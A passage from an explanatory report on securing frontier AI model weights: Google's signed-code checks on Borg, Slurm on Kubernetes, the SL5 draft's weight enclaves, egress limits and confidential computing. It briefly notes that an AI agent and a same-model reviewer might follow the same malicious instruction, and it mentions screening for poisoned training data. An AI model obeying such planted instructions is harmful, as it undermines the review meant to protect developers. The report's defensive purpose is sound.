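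1. An engineer changes a program in Google's central code repository. At least one other engineer has to approve the change.
2. A locked-down build system, which the engineer can't control, turns the approved code into a program. It signs a certificate that lists the source code, the build settings and a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. If anyone alters the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
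3. The program goes into a container, and an employee responsible for the service submits it to Borg as a job. The job will run under the service's identity, not the employee's.
4. Borg's central controller compares the job with a policy that the service's owners have written. The standard policy requires submitted code, which has normally passed review, and a traceable build. It also requires that the job's settings have gone through the same process.
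5. If the job complies, the controller gives it the cryptographic credentials it needs to prove its identity to other services, including data stores. If not, Borg doesn't start the job.

The employee therefore needs both the right to run the service and code that a colleague has approved to get at the data. The policy is itself code that someone else must review, and Google checks at least once a day that running jobs still comply with it.

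Borg, unlike a conventional Slurm cluster, can grant data access to a specific service whose code Google has traced and reviewed. A second-person approval system for Slurm would need a similar check, and Google runs its own at large scale. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that the company launches more than 4 billion containers a week.

In an emergency, however, a Google employee can start a job that nobody has reviewed if she gives a reason. Google records the code and alerts both its central security team and the service's owners. That is sensible during an outage, but the job could read a checkpoint before anyone responded to the alert. Services can also obtain approved exemptions, and Google often reviews outside code less closely than its own. Two dishonest engineers could approve each other's changes, and one acting alone might hide a flaw from her reviewer.

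The check covers what programs do with data, so it would not have helped against Linwei Ding, who copied documents he could open on his company laptop. Google's description covers user data and other sensitive information but does not mention weights. When Google (2019) first described the system publicly, it said the system had reduced insider risk but gave no measurements, so the evidence that the system works is less convincing than its design.

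### Can research code go through the same checks?

Google makes an exception for code that does not lend itself to human review before it runs, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", which is the work that matters most here. It says it uses other controls for such code but doesn't describe them.

If 200 researchers each run five changed programs a day, and a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each one before it runs, the 1,000 reviews would take about 167 hours a day. That is full-time work for about 21 people. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before learning that a one-line change didn't work.

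Reviewing settings adds to the workload. Google's standard policy requires review of the values that an operator passes to a program, but a researcher may change the learning rate or batch size many times in an afternoon. A developer could approve ranges for such numbers in advance and lock the settings that determine where the program sends its output. This would save reviewers a lot of work without letting anyone redirect a checkpoint.

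Changes to the code itself are harder. The developer could review only the part of the training software that loads and saves the weights, since it changes less often, and let researchers alter the rest freely. But both parts usually run in the same program and share its memory, so unreviewed code could read the weights once they were loaded. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the two parts separately, with a limited connection between them, and many experiments wouldn't work that way.

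Google's system also allows a weaker policy, which requires only that the company can trace a program to its source code. Google keeps that code for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never submitted it for review. Applied to research code, this policy would add little delay and would help investigators identify the program that copied a checkpoint. It might deter a researcher who fears prosecution, but it would not stop a theft or deter an intruder using someone else's account.

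Full review seems realistic for the main training run. That run lasts weeks and is too expensive to risk careless changes, so the developer probably reviews most of its code already. Full review also suits standard evaluations, because one review covers many runs. Fine-tuning with new code and research that studies the weights directly would still need some other protection.

AI agents complicate the rule that a second engineer must approve each change. If an agent writes the code and another copy of the same model reviews it, both may miss the same flaw or follow the same malicious instruction. The rule would serve its purpose only if the reviewer were a person or a system independent of the author. Human review is also harder to keep up when agents write code faster than people do.

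A developer using Kubernetes can build something similar to Google's check. Google sells its cloud customers a version in which each stage of the build process signs the container and the cluster refuses containers without the required signatures. Lees and Chuvakin admit that enforcing such rules across teams with different tools is "a huge challenge". Google at first only reported violations of its policies, but found that staff then spent their time fixing problems instead of preventing them. It now normally enforces the rules for new projects from the start. A research organisation with many personal scripts and few shared tools would find this harder than Google did, because most Google teams already used one code repository and one build system.

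### Slurm on top of Kubernetes

NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* describes how the company runs Slurm on Kubernetes using Slinky, an open-source project from SchedMD that keeps Slurm's usual commands. Each Slurm service runs in a pod, including the node daemon, which has one pod on each compute node.

| Question | What enforces the answer |
|---|---|
| Whose job runs next, and on which nodes? | Slurm |
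| How much memory and processor time may a job use? | Slurm, inside the node's pod |
| Who may replace or reconfigure Slurm's services? | Kubernetes |
| What may the node's pod reach outside itself? | Kubernetes |
| Which user may open a checkpoint? | The node's operating system, from file permissions |

The researcher's job starts inside the node daemon's pod, together with any other jobs on that node, instead of in its own pod. Kubernetes therefore cannot give the job a separate identity or check its code before it starts, and Kubernetes admission policies apply to Slurm's services instead of researchers' programs. NVIDIA states that jobs from several users on one node are "fully isolated", but the feature it refers to controls their use of resources, not their access to one another's files.

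Running Slurm on Kubernetes adds to the software that the developer has to trust. The developer still has to protect Slurm's controller and its shared authentication key. Anyone who can use Kubernetes to change the controller's pod, or to read the secrets it uses, can also take control of Slurm. The developer therefore has to monitor the administrators of both systems and fix flaws in both.

Slinky makes routine updates easier. It waits until a node's jobs have finished, then replaces the pod with a newer version, so other jobs keep running. This helps a research cluster with many short jobs, but the nodes in a weeks-long training run would keep the old version until the run ended or the developer interrupted it. Replacing the pod also doesn't patch the node's kernel.

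SchedMD also offers the reverse arrangement, slurm-bridge, in which Slurm only decides where pods should run. Programs are then ordinary pods, so Kubernetes' identities and admission policies apply to them. This is better suited to protecting weights, but researchers lose the familiar way of working that Slinky's other product preserves.

### Does the move pay for itself?

Researchers who know Slurm would have to learn Kubernetes, which is more complicated. SkyPilot, which makes a tool that hides such differences from users, estimates that a training job's description is often at least three times as long on Kubernetes. It also says that connecting an editor to a running program and debugging it is more awkward there. The company profits if both systems look difficult, but the complaint is plausible. The developer would also have to add gang scheduling to Kubernetes, because otherwise several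 large jobs can get stuck, each holding some GPUs while it waits for the rest.

Kubernetes appears to have little effect on speed. Haus reports that on Isambard-AI it raised the delay of a small message from 2.22 to 3.11 microseconds, about 40 per cent, but large transfers still reached the network's full speed. NVIDIA ran Slurm on Kubernetes on clusters, some with more than 8,000 GPUs, and measured no slowdown in communication between GPUs.

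New components can fail in new ways. The Isambard team's network isolation depended on several loosely connected programs. One of them was written for farm sensors, and its project had been inactive for more than a year and probably had no maintainer to fix security flaws. Kubernetes can also become a bottleneck. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes the company's explanation of a four-hour outage in December 2024. A new monitoring service made thousands of nodes send resource-intensive requests at once, which overwhelmed the API servers in most of OpenAI's large clusters. A developer that adds security monitoring to every node could cause the same problem.

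OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive a hurried change can be. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research environments, and in mid-August many workloads were still waiting to move to the new ones. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research", even though it was already using Kubernetes. A move from Slurm that also changed how researchers work could take longer, although a developer that timed the move to fall between major runs could avoid some of the disruption.

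Lockwood sees the main benefit of Kubernetes as recovery from a broken node without restarting the job. Changes to the training software can provide much of this, so switching to Kubernetes may not be necessary. Automatic recovery also helps security a little, because engineers have fewer reasons to sign in to the nodes.

A developer could move its workloads from Slurm to Kubernetes in stages. The Isambard team runs Kubernetes on a group of nodes set aside within its Slurm cluster and expects Slurm to keep scheduling the largest jobs. A frontier developer could start with evaluation, where fixed programs read many checkpoints and few people need access to the files. This would help only if the developer also removed the old permissions, since a researcher who could still open the same checkpoints from a Slurm login node could bypass Kubernetes.

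## Can the weights be protected without trusting the scheduler?

Even after a developer hardens Slurm or moves to Kubernetes, some people can still take the weights, especially administrators and researchers whose code has to read them. A developer can instead assume that an attacker may control the scheduler, and build the protection around the weights themselves. This protection includes strict rules about which code may run near the weights, a cap on how fast data can leave, and chips that hide the weights from the people who operate the machines. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 combines all three in a design meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

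### Inside a weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues start with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The developer trains its models on this network and uses them there for its own research. The network contains one or more weight enclaves, isolated areas for systems that need direct access to the weights of the most capable models. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen in an enclave. Everything else, including less dangerous models, stays outside the enclaves.

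A researcher who wants to run a new program on the weights must write it outside the enclave. The program can enter only after the developer has tested it against the kind of attack a state might mount and signed it cryptographically. Machines inside run only programs on an approved list, and the AI chips apply the same rule to the small pieces of code that run on them. The draft also bans interactive coding environments in the enclave, which rules out notebooks and probably ordinary shells. Google's check on its Borg cluster manager is similar but exempts some machine-learning code, whereas the draft allows no exceptions inside the enclave.

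Most experiments can run outside the enclave. When a model designs an experiment, for example, the model runs inside the enclave and sends the code out to run on confined, low-privilege machines elsewhere in the isolated network. This code does not need the full human review, because the weights are not on those machines.

Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the models or on the cryptographic keys that protect them, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest of five vetting tiers. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a secret between them, so that neither can act alone. This is much stronger than an approval step in Slurm, because an administrator can switch that step off but can't get the other half of the secret by changing a setting.

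Under the draft, outside data is also held in a separate staging area while software screens it for content designed to manipulate AI models, such as poisoned training examples, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Almost every rule reverses something that a conventional batch cluster takes for granted.

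| Cooperative-user assumption | Rule for the enclave |
|---|---|
| Users may run any code they compile | Only tested and signed code runs |
| Users may work interactively on the nodes | No interactive coding |
| File permissions are enough to separate users | Work that doesn't need the weights runs on other machines |
| Storage can rely on each node to say who is asking | Each AI chip proves its own identity with a key built into the hardware |
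| Data can move freely inside the cluster and leave it quickly | Chips encrypt what they exchange, and hardware caps what leaves |
| Administrators are honest | Sensitive operations need two people, and the chips shut out the machine's operators |

The developer still has to trust the custodians, the chip makers, and the people who review and sign code. Two custodians who conspire could do great damage.

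An enclave also protects only the copies inside it. In her May 2025 talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A developer with such copies would have to find and delete them before an enclave could help much.

### What could a batch scheduler still do?

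The draft does not mention Slurm or any other scheduler, so the scheduler's role in an enclave has to be inferred. Training still needs software that finds enough free nodes, picks ones that are close together, starts the program on all of them at once and restarts it after a failure. Slurm could do all of this without reading the weights. It would have to stop deciding which code may run and confirming who made each request, and it could not hold the keys that decrypt checkpoints.

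In such an arrangement, a researcher would have no account inside the enclave. She would submit a signed package from outside, and the scheduler would queue it. Each node would check the signature itself before starting the package, and the chips would get the decryption key from a separate service. An attacker who stole Slurm's shared key could still pose as any user, but could at most start a program that the developer had already approved.

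Slurm would need considerable changes to work this way. A Slurm job starts with a script, and a signed copy of Python or a Linux shell will run any script a user gives it, so the signature check would have to cover scripts and the job's settings, such as the output directory. The developer would also have to test and sign Slurm and its plugins. Thiergart argued in her talk that added complexity always gives attackers more to attack, and that SL5 requires radically simpler systems. By that reasoning, a developer whose enclave holds one very large run might do better with a small launch program than with a scheduler built to share a cluster among thousands of users.

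An attacker who controlled the scheduler could still stop the run, delay it or waste its machine time, and the draft counts availability among the things to protect. They could also restart an old signed program with a known flaw, unless the nodes refused withdrawn versions.

They could also try what the draft describes as a composition attack, running several individually approved operations in a particular order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The chip's firmware could check that operations arrive in an approved sequence, or the developer could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning or research into a model's internal workings.

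### How long would a theft take?

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected area. It works because the weights are so large. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a server's network connection, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 185 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need about 46 days at that rate.

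| Limit on outgoing data | 2 TB of weights | Compressed to 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's ceiling for SL5) | 40 months | 10 months |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection and that nobody notices. If legitimate traffic took up nine-tenths of a 1-megabit-per-second connection, the compressed copy would take about 460 days to send instead of 46. By then the developer would probably have a better model, though the stolen one could still be dangerous.

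The draft calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. Someone with root on every node in the enclave could not raise it, which is its main advantage over barriers in a scheduler or an operating system, all of which an administrator can change. The draft does not set a figure for the cap, but advises developers to choose one that suits the size of their model and the attackers they expect.

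An egress limit only works if the legitimate output is far smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this as an assumption and require other controls where it doesn't hold. Text output is usually small enough. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second. A developer running tens of thousands of agents would need a higher cap, which would proportionally reduce the time needed to steal the weights.

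Developers can reduce the output instead. The draft suggests deleting a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, sending out summaries of results, and moving data-intensive systems into the enclave. If nine out of ten tokens were reasoning, deleting the reasoning would let the same 1-megabit connection serve about 6,000 copies. The draft also suggests letting the best model send out only an experimental plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

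The bandwidth cap protects small amounts of data poorly. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 GB and could leave over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than two days. Thiergart pointed out in her talk that the secrets behind a training method may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes them much harder to protect than weights. A thief can also use a model's outputs to train an imitation.

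A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A portable drive can hold 2 TB, and under the draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives. The cap therefore has to be combined with physical security. The draft requires interlocking doors at every entrance to the secured area and at least two authorised people present at all times.

### Anthropic's egress limits

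At least one frontier developer already uses egress limits. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block a transfer that looks suspicious because it uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic introduced the controls with ASL-3 and described them as more specific to protecting weights than most of its other ASL-3 security measures, which it considered established good practice.

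Anthropic's limits were evidently not yet as tight as it wanted. It expected that "over time" it would become very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would have taken. Setting them had the immediate benefit of forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. A research cluster that has never measured its outbound data would probably have to do so before choosing a sensible cap.

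Anthropic also reported in 2025 that it had automated the two-person check on access to weights planned in 2024. It saw egress limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case such networks became necessary.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, does not mention egress limits, so it is unclear how tight they have become. It does describe a related project. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its live systems come from a particular set of weights, and now signs all text that its models exchange with its internal systems. So far the project has caught one rare, harmless error. Such a check might also make an egress limit more effective, because a thief who disguised pieces of the weights as the model's answers would also have to get them past the check. Anthropic does not claim this and presents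 the project as a way to protect the integrity of the model's output.

### Hiding the weights from a node's administrator

An egress limit slows down a thief who can already read the weights, while confidential computing is meant to stop even the machine's own operators from reading them. IBM's *Confidential computing* explains that on an ordinary server, whoever administers the software that runs virtual machines can read all of their memory. Protected hardware prevents this administrator from inspecting the virtual machine. For AI chips, Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference distinguishes two approaches. Either the chip has its own built-in protection, or the system extends a protected area on the ordinary processor to include the chip.

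The draft wants the protection built into the chip. Loading an encrypted checkpoint would then go roughly as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it records which firmware it is running and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built into it. This is attestation.
2. A key service on another machine checks the signature and compares the record with the versions the developer has approved.
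3. If they match, the service sends the chip the key to the checkpoint, in a form that only this chip can read.
4. The chip blocks the host machine from the relevant part of its memory and then decrypts the weights.
5. During training, the chip encrypts everything it exchanges with other chips. It also encrypts its results before the host can access them again.

Someone with root on the node could no longer read the weights in the chip's memory. They could still pose as a researcher and copy the checkpoint files, but the files would be useless without the key, which goes to approved chips and not to users. Attestation thus replaces the user identification and permission enforcement that a conventional cluster relies on the node to provide.

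An administrator could still pause the job or delete its files. Confidential computing also doesn't stop an approved program from writing the weights to its output, so it must be combined with the rules on signed code. The people who run the key service become very powerful, which is why the draft requires dual authorisation for operations on keys.

### Gaps in current chips

Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips do not yet meet their requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory protection and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor, so an attacker who breaks into that area might get at the weights. Makers of commercial chips also do not promise to withstand physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, but an SL5 developer has to consider a state that might bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery. Chips released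 since March 2026 may have narrowed these gaps.

None of the commercial designs the draft considered prevents composition attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as a promising alternative. It excludes the ordinary processor from the protected system, and its firmware checks the order of operations. This suggests the requirements are achievable, but much work remains before a research design becomes a chip that developers can buy by the hundred thousand. The draft also recommends that developers test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for instance by confirming that they reject unsigned code.

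It is also unclear how much confidential computing would slow a large training run. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that most work so far has focused on running finished models. It lists secure designs for training, and performance tests across different hardware and workloads, among the projects still needed. Training is likely to be harder because the chips would have to encrypt everything they exchange at every step. A developer would therefore want measurements from its own training software before using confidential computing for a major run.

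### How did experts rank these protections?

Gekker and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society which projects would do most for AI security. At a workshop, 14 participants rated projects for importance, and seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant "secure weight module" ranked eighth. The module would store a model's weights and do all the model's computation inside a sealed enclosure.

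The participants agreed unusually closely about confidential computing. On the original five-point scale, the standard deviation of their ratings was 0.52, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects. The exact ranks are less meaningful because a single rating could change them. To reflect the wording of the scale, the researchers counted a rating of 5 as 100 points and a rating of 4 as only 10. If one participant had changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average would have risen by at least 6 points, more than the gap between fourth and sixth place.

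Both projects score much worse on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated by dividing a project's importance by the effort it needs and by the number of existing efforts plus one. Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores, and the weight module scored 0.03. The highest score was 2.29, for a shared library of security guidance. The formula favours projects that need little effort and that nobody else has started, so a low score is a weak argument against a frontier developer buying protected chips. It is more useful for judging where a new funder's money would go furthest.

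The weight module would be simpler than confidential computing on ordinary chips. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced current systems depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, and might be simple enough to prove mathematically that it is secure. The researchers suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away.

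Such a module would not protect a training run, because the proposed design writes the weights once and then only runs the model, whereas training changes the weights at every step. It could protect the copies that developers make after training, for evaluation or internal agents.

The agenda isn't fully independent support for the SL5 draft. Gekker and a co-author, Vijay Bolina, appear in the draft's acknowledgements, and Gekker's employer sells security services to AI developers. The agenda discloses this commercial interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the work.

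### What would it do to research?

Researchers could no longer quickly change a line, run the program and look at the result, at least when working on the best model. Thiergart herself said in 2025 that the extreme separation of information typical of American secret programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry. Her solution, also in the draft, is to keep the strict area as small as possible. Most researchers would work in the wider isolated network, where they can try unreviewed code quickly.

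The burden would fall mainly on people who fine-tune the best models or study how they work internally, since they often need to run new code on the weights themselves. They could develop their methods on a smaller model outside the enclave and then submit a finished program, but this helps less if the behaviour they want to study appears only in the most capable model. The burden also depends heavily on how long testing and signing take, and the draft gives no figure for this. If approval took an hour, a researcher could try several versions of a program in a day, but if it took two days, she could try only two or three in a week. She could partly make up for the delay by submitting many variations at once.

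Anthropic built prototype environments partly to measure how much stricter security reduces productivity, but its roadmap gives no results. Those results would be valuable evidence, because most other estimates are guesses by people who either want stricter security or expect to suffer from it.

A network without outside connections also can't serve customers, so a developer that sells access to a model needs a copy of its weights somewhere less isolated. In 2025, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a developer could offer its models to users at SL5. Enclaves may therefore be most useful for models that a company has not released or keeps for its own research.

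### Finding faults without looking inside

An enclave without interactive tools would make it much harder to investigate faults like the one Meta's engineers traced by reading the damaged weights.

The developer could prepare many of the tools in advance. For example, Meta's test that compares checkpoints from different machines could run as a signed program that reports only which machine's checkpoint differed. Gekker and colleagues suggest something similar for the weight module, with signed error reports and limited measurements that reveal nothing about the weights.

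An unfamiliar fault is harder to handle, because the engineers may need to write a new tool and wait for approval while the run is idle or producing bad results. If GPU time cost $2 an hour, each hour of waiting on a 100,000-GPU run would cost $200,000. Managers would be tempted to allow emergency access, as Google does on Borg. A developer could reduce the temptation by keeping reviewers on call day and night to review new diagnostic tools, which would be cheap compared with an idle cluster.

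Confidential computing can also hide an attack from the developer's own security team. Gekker and colleagues say that developers lack monitoring tools that work within its limits and are unsure how to respond to an incident when they cannot inspect the protected area, and that both problems hinder adoption. The developer can still monitor the enclave's boundary, where traffic is limited and easier to analyse than inside a cluster.

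### Can training still span several sites?

The largest runs may need more electricity and space than one site can provide, but the draft confines each weight enclave to a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the egress limit has to be moved on encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative way to train under this rule. Each site would carry out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately, and the sites would exchange updates once a day by courier. Capacity would be sufficient, since 2 TB a day is equivalent to a steady connection of about 185 megabits per second, but the delay would be a problem. A run at Meta's recent pace takes about 18 seconds per step, so each site would complete roughly 4,800 steps before receiving the others' updates. Whether a frontier model would train well this way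 is an open research question.

A developer could avoid the problem by building one very large site. The draft seems to allow an enclave to span several nearby buildings joined by protected cables, although it does not define exactly what counts as one facility. The rule might also change. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether encryption devices can secure long-distance connections against a state, even with two devices from different makers in series, and have asked for evidence. If such connections proved safe, training across sites would be easier to reconcile with SL5.

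### How finished is the draft?

The draft is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it substantially. It covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary security controls to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Developers would certify their own secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government inspection.

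Many of the individual parts are already used elsewhere. Governments have long used isolated networks and two-person rules, Google checks signed code at enormous scale, and cloud companies sell confidential computing. But the combination remains unproven. No developer has publicly reported training a frontier model in an enclave that follows the draft's rules.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were still finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. That was her impression, and security has since improved at Anthropic at least. A developer could still benefit from adopting only part of the draft. For example, it could put an egress limit around an existing Slurm cluster without changing how researchers submit jobs. The limit would hold against both a dishonest researcher and a cluster administrator, as long as neither controlled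 the hardware that enforces it.
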